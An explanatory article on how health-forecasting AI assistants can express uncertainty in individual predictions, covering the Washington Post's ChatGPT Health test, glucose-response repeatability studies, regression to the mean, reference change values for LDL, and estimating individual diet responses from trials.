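# How health-forecasting assistants should communicate uncertainty in individual predictions

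## What health-forecasting assistants predict and why the answers are uncertain

A health-forecasting assistant is an AI system that uses one person's data, such as watch readings, meal logs or blood tests, to predict what will happen in that person's body. It usually predicts a biomarker, which is a measurable sign of the body's state, such as blood glucose, resting heart rate, or LDL cholesterol (the kind that raises the risk of heart disease). Some assistants are general chatbots linked to health records, and others are narrow apps that come with a sensor. With both kinds, the data rarely determine the answer for one individual, so a good answer has to indicate how far off it might be, in a form the person can use.

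### The Washington Post test

In January 2026, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had just opened to people on a waiting list. He connected ten years of Apple Watch data, some 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. He got an F, as he recounts in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. When he objected, the chatbot called the grade a blunt readout from device data alone and offered a better one if he added his medical records. After he added them, the grade rose to a D. He then repeated the question several times and got grades ranging from F to B.

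His doctor rejected the F outright and thought his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis baseless.

Much of the bad grade came from VO2 max, the greatest amount of oxygen a body can consume during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask. The watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that the estimates can run low, by 13% on average. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability, the variation in timing between beats, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the basis of an assessment. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate changed sharply whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices were measuring differently, yet ChatGPT treated the readings as a clear signal about his health. It also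 sometimes left out his recent blood tests, although it had access to them, and failed to retain his age and sex between conversations.

Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, gave Fowler a C, then between a C and a B- when he repeated the request. It also largely accepted the VO2 max estimate, grading it D+. Neither assistant mentioned lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that his doctor decided to test for.

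OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the wide swings. It said that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working on stability before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary. Both companies added that their products do not provide clinical assessments. These explanations do little to help users, because someone who asks once and gets a D can't know that the same question could have returned a B.

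The test involved only one man and an early version of a product that OpenAI has since rebuilt, and Fowler did not report how many times he asked. In the same week, a US health official, Amy Gleason, gave a favourable account of her daughter's use of ChatGPT Health for a rare disease, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). A builder can't learn from either account how often such answers are wrong. Fowler's doctor made a judgement that at least concerned heart attacks, but a grade of D specifies no event or date. Even if the grade came out the same every time, nothing that later happens to Fowler's heart could show it to be right or wrong.

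### What the assistants of late 2026 offer

OpenAI opened the successor product, Health in ChatGPT, to US users in July. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Users on the free plan and most paid plans can connect Apple Health and US medical records. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the assistant then compares a new lab result with older ones, explains trends, and can send an update when it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

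The other general assistants make similar offers. In January, Anthropic began a beta that links Claude to health records and phone health data for paying US subscribers. Copilot Health, in preview for US subscribers to Microsoft 365, shows cards with observations and suggestions drawn from the user's own data, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, adds Amazon's One Medical assistant and Verily Me, in which licensed clinicians review the records. These companies mostly promise to explain and summarise, and seldom promise a forecast. But a user who has uploaded ten years of data will ask how their health is going to turn out, and a chatbot will usually answer.

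Device makers' products come closer to prediction. Google released its Health Coach worldwide in May. It uses sleep and exercise data, food logs and medical records to suggest what to do each day. Later this year it is due to receive glucose readings from Lingo, a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin. Abbott (2026), which makes Lingo, says in the small print that individual responses may vary. Google's wearables will also track signs of insulin resistance, according to Bloomberg's *Google Wearables to Track Insulin Resistance in Consumer Tech First* (2026). Apple (2026) has announced a readiness score, meant to tell wearers how much their body can take on. It has also announced a redesigned Health app, which should arrive before the end of the year, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign*.

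The most straightforward forecasts come from companies that sell glucose sensors to people with diabetes. Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app projects glucose over the next 30 minutes, the next two hours and the coming night. The two-hour projection includes the likelihood of going low, going high or staying in range, according to Accu-Chek. The app shows no forecasts while glucose is below about 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) or falling toward that level, because the user should be dealing with the low. It also suspends low-glucose warnings for 20 minutes after the user logs carbohydrates.

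Abbott's rival feature uses a photograph or description of a meal to predict, before the user eats, whether it will have a minor, moderate or major effect on glucose, shown as green, yellow or orange. If the user wears one of the company's sensors, the app checks the reading after the meal, typically within three hours, and assigns a final colour, according to Abbott's *How does Libre Assist work?* (2026).

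### Two questions, A and B

How well anyone can check an answer depends on whether the outcome soon becomes known, and on whether the user asked what will happen or what would happen if they changed something.

| | Outcome arrives within hours | Outcome arrives after months or years |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | **Question A:** How high will my glucose be an hour after this lunch? | Will I have a heart attack in the next ten years? |
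| What will happen if I change something? | Will my glucose rise less if I eat the salad before the bread? | **Question B:** What will my LDL cholesterol be in three months if I change my diet? |

Question A offers some of the most favourable conditions for health forecasting. A person wearing a CGM sees the outcome an hour later, and the assistant can make a new forecast at lunch the next day. After a few months, it has a long record of forecasts and results for this one user, which shows how often it was close.

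With question B, the user waits three months for a single blood test. The test measures the user's LDL after the new diet, but nothing can show what it would have been that month on the old diet. If LDL falls by 10 mg/dL, the diet may have caused all, some or none of the drop.

Companies already sell products that address something close to question B. SiPhox Health, a home blood-testing firm, urges customers to "hit your outlook by your next test". NutraIngredients' *InsideTracker study highlights rise of biomarker-driven supplement personalization* (2026) reports that among users of the blood-testing company InsideTracker, only 20.4% of those who started with raised LDL cholesterol had improved by their second test, compared with 57.1% of those who started with low vitamin D. These are the company's own figures, and they include people whose results improved for any reason.

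A user may not notice when an assistant moves from predicting what will happen to claiming what a change would do. When Libre Assist makes a colour-coded prediction of a moderate or major effect, it adds tips, such as eating the fibre before the starch. The sensor reading after lunch can support the prediction, but it cannot show how the meal would have gone without the tip.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

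Some of the uncertainty comes from the body itself. If a person eats the same lunch on two ordinary days, the two glucose peaks will differ. Sleep, stress and walking explain part of the difference, but the rest can't be traced to a cause. The same is true of LDL cholesterol in two blood samples taken two weeks apart. This is called within-person variation, which is how much a value changes from one occasion to the next when nothing relevant has changed.

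Measurement also adds error. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate jumped on the days he switched to a new watch, but the jumps came from the change of device rather than a change in his actual heart rate.

Missing or wrong inputs also make forecasts uncertain. The Roche app cannot detect an unlogged meal until the food starts to change the user's glucose, which takes at least 20 minutes, so a forecast issued just after an unlogged lunch may be less accurate. Accu-Chek tells users that the app also has no information about planned exercise, alcohol, stress or illness. OpenAI warns that a medical record may still list a drug that the patient has stopped taking.

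A model can also have learned from too little labelled data, even when its total training data is enormous. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a general model of wearable data that Google researchers trained on more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. Those recordings didn't include who was ill, and labelled data are laborious and expensive to collect, so the researchers had to use studies with 13,985 participants to connect the patterns to health. SensorFM beat conventional models on 34 of 35 prediction tasks, but on 6 of the 30 tasks that allowed the comparison, it failed to beat a model that had only demographic facts about the person.

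The user may be unlike the people whose data trained the model. Abbott sells Lingo to adults who do not use insulin, so a model trained only on Lingo wearers would have almost no data from people who inject insulin before lunch. Its answer to question A for such a person would be a guess, however many Lingo wearers were in the training data. The guess would look the same on the screen as any other forecast.

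Finally, the data may show that two things go together without showing whether one causes the other. In *The Narrative Machine* (Timmerman Report, 2026), David Shaywitz describes an engineer in India who combined his calendar with his heart-rate data and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". It may have been right, but the data would look the same if that colleague attended only the meetings before a deadline, or if their meetings came straight after the engineer's second coffee. This is the main difficulty with Question B, because people who change their diet often change their exercise, weight or medication at the same time.

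Builders need to know which of these sources of uncertainty they are dealing with, because the remedies differ. A reminder to log lunch fixes a missing input, and more varied training data helps with unusual users. Learning what a diet causes generally takes an experiment, which more of the same watch data can't replace. Nothing removes within-person variation, so forecasts have to include it in their stated uncertainty.

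None of the six explains why ChatGPT's grade varied from F to B. Fowler's heart and records did not change between requests, so the variation came from the assistant. A developer can find it before release by asking the same question many times.

### Prediction intervals, coverage and calibration

Suppose an assistant answers question A with "150 mg/dL" (the numbers here are invented). This is a point forecast, a single value with no range. It will nearly always be off by some amount, and the user cannot tell whether to expect an error of 5 mg/dL or 50 mg/dL.

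A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value a stated share of the time, for example "between 120 and 185, with 90% confidence." If an assistant gives 90% intervals for 200 lunches, about 180 of the readings should fall inside them. The share that actually falls inside is called the coverage. If only 140 readings do, coverage is 70% and the assistant's ranges are too narrow. Very wide ranges easily achieve high coverage, but a range from 40 to 400 would contain almost every reading and be too vague to help anyone. The most useful forecast gives the narrowest range that still achieves the stated coverage.

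Probability forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. The Roche app, for instance, gives a likelihood that glucose will go high. If the app is well calibrated, glucose goes high on about 30% of the occasions when it gives a likelihood of 30%. One high reading after a 30% forecast is not enough to tell whether the app is well calibrated.

Abbott could apply a rougher version of this test to its colour ratings by counting how many green meals turned out to have a minor effect. The test doesn't work for a letter grade for heart health, because there is no outcome to count.

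Both measures are averages, so they can hide differences between users. For example, an assistant's 90% ranges could have 98% coverage for the half of its users whose glucose is steady and 82% for the other half. Overall coverage would be 90%, but people in the less steady half would get misses 18% of the time, nearly twice the stated 10%. With question A, one of these users could discover this from a few months of lunches. With question B, each user gets only one result every three months, so any check has to pool many people, and a good pooled score doesn't show how well the forecast fits the person asking.

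## Working out what a person's own measurements can show

An assistant with months of a user's readings can look up what happened the last time that person ate the same lunch, instead of relying on averages over other people. But a person's response to the same meal varies from day to day, and the more it varies, the less reliably one past response predicts the next. Researchers can measure this variation by serving people the same meal twice.

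### The same meal a week apart

Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, used data from two feeding trials at the US National Institutes of Health. Thirty adults without diabetes lived on a ward and ate from seven-day menus that ran twice, so they ate each meal again about a week later, at a similar time of day. The four diets were low-fat plant-based, ketogenic (very low in carbohydrate), high in ultra-processed food, and unprocessed. All participants wore a Dexcom continuous glucose monitor (CGM), and about half also wore an Abbott one.

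For each meal, the researchers calculated the incremental area under the curve, expressed as the average rise in glucose above its starting level over the next two hours. They compared 1,189 responses to duplicate meals. The correlation between the first and second response was 0.46 on the Abbott sensor and 0.45 on the Dexcom. A correlation of 0 would mean the first response was no help in predicting the second, and 1 would mean it predicted the second exactly.

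The average difference between the two weeks was close to zero, but individual pairs differed widely. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from −29.8 to 28.4 mg/dL on the Abbott sensor and from −29.4 to 32.1 on the Dexcom. The glucose drink that doctors use to test for diabetes raised these participants' glucose by an average of about 40 mg/dL over two hours. A person's responses to two servings of the same lunch could therefore differ by about three quarters of that rise.

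Hengist and colleagues also calculated an intraclass correlation, which here measures the share of variation due to lasting differences between participants after accounting for the meal. It was 0.28 for Abbott and 0.17 for Dexcom. Researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor.

A person's glucose responses varied about as much after identical meals as after different ones. On the Dexcom sensor, responses to identical meals had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 11.2 mg/dL, compared with 10.9 and 11.0 for different meals within a week. On the Abbott sensor, the standard deviation was 10.1 for identical meals, compared with 11.7 for different meals in the first week and 10.6 in the second. Only the 11.7 differed from the figure for identical meals by more than chance would easily explain.

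The preprint, *Imprecision nutrition?* (Hengist, Ong and colleagues, 2023), used 1,056 duplicate comparisons and gave similar results, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.43, intraclass correlations of 0.31 and 0.14, and limits of agreement near ±31 mg/dL. It detected no difference between identical and different meals on either sensor. The final version is slightly more favorable to the idea of personal meal responses, and its title no longer describes them as "unreliable".

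Participants were served identical meals but did not always eat identical amounts, which could have weakened the correlations. The trials were designed to measure how much people eat on different diets, so participants could leave food and snack between meals. Hengist and colleagues weighed the leftovers and repeated the analysis using only pairs of meals in which the person's intake differed by no more than 100 kcal. The correlations barely changed. Restricting the analysis to days with few snacks raised them to 0.59 and 0.48, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

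Knowing what else the person had been doing also didn't help much. Differences in carbohydrate eaten, snacks, exercise, eating speed and starting glucose together explained at most 25% of the variation between duplicates. Most of that came from starting glucose, which the calculation subtracts from every later reading, so an unusually low start makes the whole rise look bigger. When the researchers used total glucose instead of the rise, the logged behaviours explained only 3 to 4%. Staff on a ward recorded these meals and exercise. A phone app that relies on users to log their own meals will have worse information, and its users' daily lives will vary more.

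### Regression to the mean

An assistant might look through a week of meals, pick the third of them that raised glucose least, and recommend eating those again. In the preprint's Abbott data, meals chosen this way were 93% below the average rise in week one, but the same meals were only 48% below it in week two. The meals that raised glucose most in week one also moved back toward the average.

This is regression to the mean. Any group picked for extreme results contains some meals that really are unusual and some that were measured on an unusual day, and the unusual days don't repeat. If the two weeks have a similar spread, a meal's expected distance from the average in week two is its distance in week one multiplied by the correlation between the weeks. The preprint's correlations of 0.47 and 0.43 give predictions close to the actual week-two results.

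| Meals chosen in week one | Week one | Predicted for week two | Observed in week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third, Abbott | 93% below average | 44% below | 48% below |
| Lowest third, Dexcom | 123% below | 53% below | 49% below |
| Highest third, Abbott | 99% above | 47% above | 59% above |
| Highest third, Dexcom | 132% above | 57% above | 60% above |

(A figure more than 100% below average means that glucose spent the two hours below its starting level, on balance.)

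About half of the apparent advantage remained, so one week of readings was of some use, but an assistant should not promise the user the full 93%.

An assistant can build the correction into its answer. Say a user's lunches raise glucose by an average of 20 mg/dL over two hours, and a new lunch raised it by 40. With a correlation of 0.45, the best guess for the next serving is 20 + 0.45 × 20, or 29 mg/dL. The new lunch probably raises this user's glucose more than their average lunch does, but the difference is about half what the first reading suggested.

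Regression to the mean also makes useless advice look effective. If an assistant suggests a walk whenever a lunch produces a very high reading, the reading will usually be lower the next time the user eats that lunch, whether or not they walk. A user who does walk will naturally credit the walk. The colour that Abbott's Libre Assist assigns after a meal has the same weakness when it rests on a single response, because a lunch rated orange has a fair chance of being rated yellow next time even if the recipe is the same.

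### How many repeats are enough

Averaging several servings of the same meal reduces the noise. Let *r* be the share of the variation in single responses that repeats, so that 1 − *r* is noise. If the noise differs independently from one occasion to the next, the average of *n* servings keeps all the repeatable part and only (1 − *r*)/*n* of the noise. The share of the variation in these averages that repeats, known as their reliability, is then

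reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.45, five servings give 2.25/2.80, or 0.80, a level that many researchers would accept.

The figure of 0.45 probably overstates the signal within one person, because Hengist and colleagues calculated it over all participants and all four diets at once. Some of the agreement between weeks arises because a ketogenic dinner barely raises anyone's glucose and a starchy one does, which a user can learn from the label. Some arises because certain people's glucose rises more than other people's after almost everything. Neither pattern helps a user decide which of two ordinary lunches suits them better.

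The spreads in the final version give a rough answer to that narrower question because they compare lunches with other lunches on the same diet. When sources of variation are independent, their squared standard deviations add up. On the Abbott sensor, the average squared standard deviation is about 125 for different meals and 102 for identical ones. Identical meals differ only through noise, so only about 23 of the 125, or 18%, is left for real differences between meals. On the Dexcom sensor, identical meals varied slightly more than different ones, so the same subtraction leaves nothing for real differences.

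| Servings averaged | Reliability if *r* = 0.45 | Reliability if *r* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The 18% is a crude figure from a small group, and the true one could easily be half or twice as large, but it changes the practical advice. It is reasonable to ask an interested user to repeat a lunch five times, but few people will eat the same weighed lunch 20 times. An assistant might do better to pool similar meals, since a user who eats rice in many forms will have 20 rice lunches long before 20 identical ones. The drawback is that the answer then applies to rice in general rather than to a specific lunch.

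Other studies have found better repeatability, often with simpler food. Hengist and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which responses to duplicate servings of bread or muffins were fairly reliable, but argue that such foods are unlike the mixed meals people want advice about. Researchers also often design test foods to differ widely in carbohydrate. The noise may be no smaller in these studies, but it matters less when the foods differ that much.

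Even then, a result described as good can be modest. In *Glucotypes reveal new patterns of glucose dysregulation*, 30 people ate three standard breakfasts twice each. The paper describes the reproducibility as good, with an average correlation of 0.5 between repeats. The average correlation between different people was 0.4, so a person's own earlier response was only slightly more informative than someone else's. *Are there interindividual differences in the reactive hypoglycaemia response to breakfast?* reports almost no correlation when a dozen young men ate the same breakfast twice. That trial examined only the change in glucose after two hours, and with so few men, its 90% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.52, which includes the ward result.

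A better design would repeat each meal more often and control more tightly how much participants eat. *Are postprandial glucose responses sufficiently person-specific to use in personalized dietary advice?* describes a protocol that does both. Participants eat a fully controlled diet for nine weeks, going through the same three-week menu three times.

Repeatability also depends on the measure used. In *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology*, a review mainly about type 2 diabetes, Belani (2026) concludes that average glucose after a meal repeats well, while the incremental area and the time to the peak vary more from day to day. The ward data partly support this. When Hengist and colleagues used total glucose instead of the rise, the intraclass correlation increased from 0.31 to 0.57 on the Abbott sensor, but only from 0.14 to 0.23 on the Dexcom.

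This is fairly helpful for question A, how high glucose will be, because that question concerns a level. A few weeks of readings can show whether a user's glucose usually runs high, and if it does, it will probably be high after lunch too. Knowing the user's usual level helps much less with choosing between two lunches, because it is the same for both.

Question A has an added difficulty because it asks about a fixed moment. *Within-person modeling of postprandial glucose using multimodal wearable data* covers 485 everyday meals eaten by ten people. Their glucose peaked about 30 to 90 minutes after the meal, and the timing varied widely within the same person. One hour after eating, a person's glucose may therefore be rising on one day and falling on another. An assistant could forecast the highest value in the next two hours more consistently than the value at 60 minutes, and most users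 probably meant the highest value.

### Whether the sensor or the body is varying

Some of the difference between a person's glucose readings after two identical lunches could come from the sensor. Merino, Linenberg and colleagues tested this in *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet* (2022) by having 394 people wear two sensors at once. Several of the researchers worked for ZOE, a company that sells personalised nutrition advice, and the data came from its research programme.

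Two sensors of the same Abbott model typically differed by 3.7% in their measurements of the glucose rise after a standard meal, expressed as a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean). With an Abbott and a Dexcom sensor, the figure was 12.5%. But when the same person had the same glucose drink on two different days, it was about 30%. Merino and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from the person and the meal, and that sensors are good enough for personalised advice.

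The first half of that conclusion has independent support. In *Equivalent Glycemic Load and Insulinemic Responses Elicited by Low-Carbohydrate Foods*, 25 healthy adults ate the same portion of white bread twice, and the researchers measured glucose in blood plasma rather than with a sensor. The variation between duplicates was 28.6%, almost the same as with the glucose drink. The same person's body evidently responds differently to the same food on different days.

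A glucose sensor can measure one lunch consistently, but the next serving of the same lunch can give a different result, and the user needs to know about the next serving. Two sensors of the same model can also share an error. Hengist and colleagues compared sensor readings with blood from a vein during standard drinks and meals. The average glucose rise was about the same by both methods, but individual results correlated at only 0.73 for Abbott and 0.72 for Dexcom. The scatter between sensor and blood was at least as large as the scatter between duplicate meals, although the researchers had fewer pairs for this comparison. Sensor error and bodily variation both seem to matter, but nobody has yet shown convincingly how much each contributes.

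Readings differ more between sensor brands than between sensors of the same brand. An earlier study from the same NIH laboratory found a rank correlation of 0.43 between the meal rankings of two brands worn at once, whereas Merino and colleagues found 0.68. Sensor position may explain part of the gap, because the NIH participants wore one sensor on the arm and the other on the abdomen, while the ZOE participants wore both on their arms. Either way, an assistant should treat a change of sensor brand as a break in the user's record, as it should have done with Fowler's new watches.

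Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. Hutchins, Betts and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of error at the University of Bath in *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia*. Fifteen healthy adults came in seven times and had a glucose drink, whole fruit, blended fruit or a fruit smoothie in one of several forms. The researchers compared readings from an Abbott sensor with finger-prick blood samples over two hours.

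The sensors read 0.9 mmol/L (about 16 mg/dL) too high on average, both before and after eating. This pushed many readings over a common threshold, 7.8 mmol/L (140 mg/dL), and the sensors showed roughly four times as many minutes above it as the finger-prick samples did. Subtracting the difference between each person's sensor and finger-prick readings at the start of the test reduced this to about twice as many. The difference varied between people, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting 16 mg/dL from everyone's readings.

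Hutchins and colleagues found some signs that the error depends on the food. The smoothie's glycaemic index, which compares a food's effect with that of pure glucose, was 53 (low) by finger prick and 69 (the top of the medium range) by sensor. Whole fruit came fifth of the seven tests by finger prick and last by sensor. However, the error in the two-hour rise did not vary significantly by food, so some of this reordering may be due to chance.

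Outside experts mostly agreed with the warning but questioned the measurements used for comparison. Sufyan Hussain, a diabetes physician at King's College London who has advised Abbott, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at continuous glucose monitors* that the trial was small and used finger-prick meters instead of laboratory tests. Adam Collins, a nutrition researcher at the University of Surrey, said he had seen two sensors on the same person give different readings, and had seen the same with two finger-prick meters.

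An assistant answering question A can easily miss a constant sensor error, because the same sensor supplies both the data for the forecast and the reading used to check it. If the assistant predicts 150 mg/dL and the sensor reads 150 an hour later, the forecast would be recorded as correct even if the blood level was 134. The assistant could then wrongly tell a healthy user that lunch had pushed their glucose over 140. Only an occasional comparison with a blood glucose measurement would reveal the error.

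### Whether an LDL result has really changed

With question B, the user has far fewer measurements, often one before the change of diet and one after. Suppose LDL cholesterol was 130 mg/dL in the first test and 110 three months later. The assistant should first consider whether the user's underlying LDL level fell at all, and then whether the diet caused the fall.

Laboratory medicine has a standard way to work out what a person's own measurements can show. *Rationale for using data on biological variation* describes a person's results as varying around an individual set-point. Results differ from the set-point because of laboratory error (CVa) and within-person variation (CVi), both expressed as percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that CVa is 3% and CVi is 8%. If the two are independent, their squares add, so a single result typically differs from the set-point by √(3² + 8²), or about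 8.5%.

Comparing two results brings in this error twice, which multiplies it by √2 and gives 12.1%. For a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. A person whose set-point hasn't moved will therefore show a difference smaller than 1.96 × 12.1%, about 24%, on 95% of occasions. This threshold is the reference change value:

RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²).

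The fall from 130 to 110 mg/dL is 15%, well below the threshold. The fall would exceed the threshold only if the second result were below about 99 mg/dL.

The person's LDL may still have fallen. Under the same assumptions, someone whose underlying LDL hadn't changed would see a fall this large about one time in ten. The underlying change could be anything from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of about 8%. An assistant that said "your LDL is down 15%" would report the two tests correctly but claim too much about the person, and "no change" would be just as hard to defend.

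The threshold is only as reliable as the variation figures used to calculate it. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) maintains a public database of these figures at biologicalvariation.eu. Its *Meta Analysis for Apolipoprotein B* covers a protein on the surface of LDL particles that some doctors prefer as a measure of risk, and gives a within-person variation of 6.2%, with a confidence interval from 3.3% to 13.5%. With the same 3% laboratory error, the reference change value is 19%, but it would be 12% using the low end of the interval and 38% using the high end. A 15% fall in apolipoprotein B would count as a real change only with the 12% threshold.

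These are also figures for groups. Some people's LDL is steadier than average, and for them a 15% fall is stronger evidence than the formula suggests. A company with repeated blood tests from its own customers could estimate the variation in the population it serves. *The BV calculator* (Çubukçu, Carobene and colleagues, 2026) describes a free web tool for making such estimates. Two tests from one customer aren't enough to estimate that person's own variation, because the difference between them could be noise or a real change.

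Taking more samples helps here, as it does with the lunches. If the user gives two samples on separate days before the diet and two more at the end, and the errors are independent, comparing the averages lowers the threshold from 24% to about 17%. Three samples before and three after lower it to 14%, so a 15% fall would exceed it.

People tend to skip the samples before the diet, and nobody can collect them later. These samples are especially important because people often change what they eat after a worrying result. A result that prompts action is more likely than most to have been high by chance, so the next one will tend to be lower even if the user's diet stays the same. Some of the InsideTracker customers who started with raised LDL and later improved will have improved for this reason. If someone has just seen a result of 130 and wants to start a diet, the most useful advice an assistant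 can give may be to have a second blood test first.

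## Applying group evidence to one person's change of diet

Repeated blood tests can show that a user's LDL cholesterol really fell, but not how much of the fall the diet caused. Researchers estimate the diet's average effect by randomly assigning some people to the new diet and the rest to their usual one, then comparing the groups' average changes. Question B is about the individual response, the difference the diet makes in one particular person.

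### Different results without different responses

A diet that lowers LDL by 12 mg/dL on average might lower it by 12 in everyone, or by 24 in half of people and not at all in the rest. Differences between participants' results in a trial don't show which is true, because those results also depend on things other than the diet. In DIETFITS, a Stanford trial of two weight-loss diets, participants lost an average of 13 pounds in a year, but some lost upward of 60 and others gained more than 20, according to Stanford Medicine's *Debating low fat vs low carb diets* (2018). The diet may have helped even someone who gained 20 pounds, if they would have gained 30 without it.

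The statistician Stephen Senn has criticised this mistake for years. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) gives the example of a headache trial in which 60% of people are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% after a placebo. A trial that treats each person once would give the same figures whether paracetamol works every time for 60% of people or 60% of the time for everyone. Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients each took two doses of one drug. Fourteen responded only to the higher dose, as expected, but eight responded only to the lower one. Someone who responds to a lower dose would normally respond to a higher one too, so the most likely explanation is that the same patient's result varied from one occasion to the next.

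Atkinson, Williamson and Batterham, in *Issues in the determination of “responders” and “non-responders” in physiological research*, show that counting responders can mislead. They simulated an exercise programme that raised VO2 max by exactly 3.6 ml/kg/min in each of 1,000 people, then added ordinary within-person variation to the measurements. About 36% of these people appeared to improve by at least 5 ml/kg/min, although none of them really had. In a simulated control group that did no training, 13% also appeared to improve by at least that much.

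### Subtracting the control group's spread

The control group shows how much results vary when nobody changes diet. Atkinson and Batterham (2015), in *True and false interindividual differences in the physiological response to an intervention*, therefore proposed comparing the spread of changes in the two groups. A dieter's change in LDL is the change that would have happened anyway plus the response to the diet. If the two are unrelated, their squared standard deviations add, so

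SD(response) = √(SD²diet − SD²control).

Suppose a three-month diet lowers LDL by an average of 12 mg/dL, while the control group's average doesn't change. The standard deviation of the changes is 18 mg/dL in the diet group and 16 mg/dL in the control group. Laboratory error and within-person variation alone would give about 16 mg/dL for someone who starts at 130 mg/dL and has one test before and one after. The standard deviation of true responses to the diet is then √(18² − 16²), or about 8 mg/dL.

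If everything follows a normal distribution, these figures give three 95% ranges, depending on the standard deviation used. The top row of the table assumes 150 people in each group.

| What the range describes | 95% range for the change in LDL, mg/dL |
|---|---|
| The diet's average effect | −16 to −8 |
| The diet's effect on this person | −28 to +4 |
| The change this person will see between two blood tests | −47 to +23 |

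An assistant has to say which range it is giving. Published trials usually report only the average effect and its confidence interval. The review *Beyond Calories* reports that in DIETFITS, LDL ended up 5.74 mg/dL lower on the low-fat diet than on the low-carbohydrate one, with a confidence interval from 9.38 to 2.09 lower. If an assistant gave those limits as the range for one user, it would sound far more certain than the evidence allows. But if it gave only the widest range, the user might conclude that the diet could raise their LDL by 23 mg/dL. In the illustration, about a quarter of dieters would see a higher result on their second test, but the diet itself would have raised LDL in only about 7% of them.

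A user's own result only slightly changes the best estimate of the diet's effect on them. Before the test, that estimate is −12 mg/dL, with a range from −28 to +4. Suppose the user's LDL then falls from 130 to 110. Only 68/324 of the variation in the diet group's changes, or 21%, comes from differences in response, so the new estimate is −12 + 0.21 × (−20 + 12), or about −14, with a range from −28 to +1. Telling every user "−12" would typically be wrong by about 8 mg/dL, while treating each user's own before-and-after change as the effect would typically be wrong by 16. Senn similarly notes that the average cholesterol of all participants can predict an individual's level better than that person's own single measurement.

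The subtraction depends on several assumptions. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, a systematic review that uses the formula, calls equal within-person variation in both groups a fundamental one. A diet that made people's eating more erratic would violate this assumption, and the extra variation would be mistaken for differences in response. People's responses must also be unrelated to how their LDL would have changed without the diet. If the diet helps most those whose LDL would otherwise have risen, it pulls the dieters' results closer together, and the formula underestimates how much responses vary.

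Even when the assumptions hold, the range from −28 to +4 describes only the effect of being assigned to the diet, because the spread of responses includes differences in how closely people followed it. The range also covers a single three-month period. As with Senn's headaches, a person who responds strongly this time may not do so next time, and a trial that tests each person once can't show whether they would.

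The spread is also hard to estimate. With 150 people in each group, the 95% interval for the illustrative 8 mg/dL would run from zero to about 13. If the spread were zero, everyone's LDL would fall by 12 mg/dL, but if it were 13, the range for one person would be −37 to +13. Real trials have the same problem. In *Heavy resistance exercise training in older men*, the changes in leg strength after eight weeks had standard deviations of 20 newton-metres in the exercise group and 14 in the sedentary group. The formula gives a standard deviation of 14 for individual responses, but the interval runs from −5 to 21. (A negative value means that the control group may have varied more.) Trials large enough to measure an average effect well are often too small to show whether people respond differently.

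### What trials of personalised diets have tested

A good trial of a personalised diet may not show whether the company's forecasts for individuals are right. If the diet group does better, the cause may be the forecasts, the coaching, the reminders or generally sensible advice. Testing the forecasts requires a comparison in which only the forecast differs.

In the DIETFITS trial, reported in *Effect of Low-Fat vs Low-Carbohydrate Diet on 12-Month Weight Loss*, Gardner, Trepanowski and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 609 overweight adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet, with 22 group sessions over the year. They tested whether a genetic pattern or a person's insulin secretion could predict which diet would work better for that person. Average weight loss was 5.3 kg on the low-fat diet and 6.0 kg on the low-carbohydrate diet, a difference that could easily be due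 to chance. Neither the genetic pattern (P = 0.20) nor insulin secretion (P = 0.47) was significantly related to which diet worked better. Other traits might be better predictors, and a trial of this size could miss a weak relationship. Weight loss varied widely, but the trial had no group that kept its usual diet for comparison, so we can't tell how much of that variation came from differences in how people responded to the diets.

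*The Personalized Nutrition Study (POINTS)* tested a forecast that used ten genetic variants to label 145 people as likely to do better on either a high-fat or a high-carbohydrate diet. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the matching diet or the other one. After 12 weeks, the 122 people in the analysis had lost an average of 5.3 kg on matching diets and 4.8 kg on mismatched ones. The adjusted difference was 0.6 kg, with an interval from 2.1 kg in favour of matching to 0.9 kg against it. The labels had no detectable value, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

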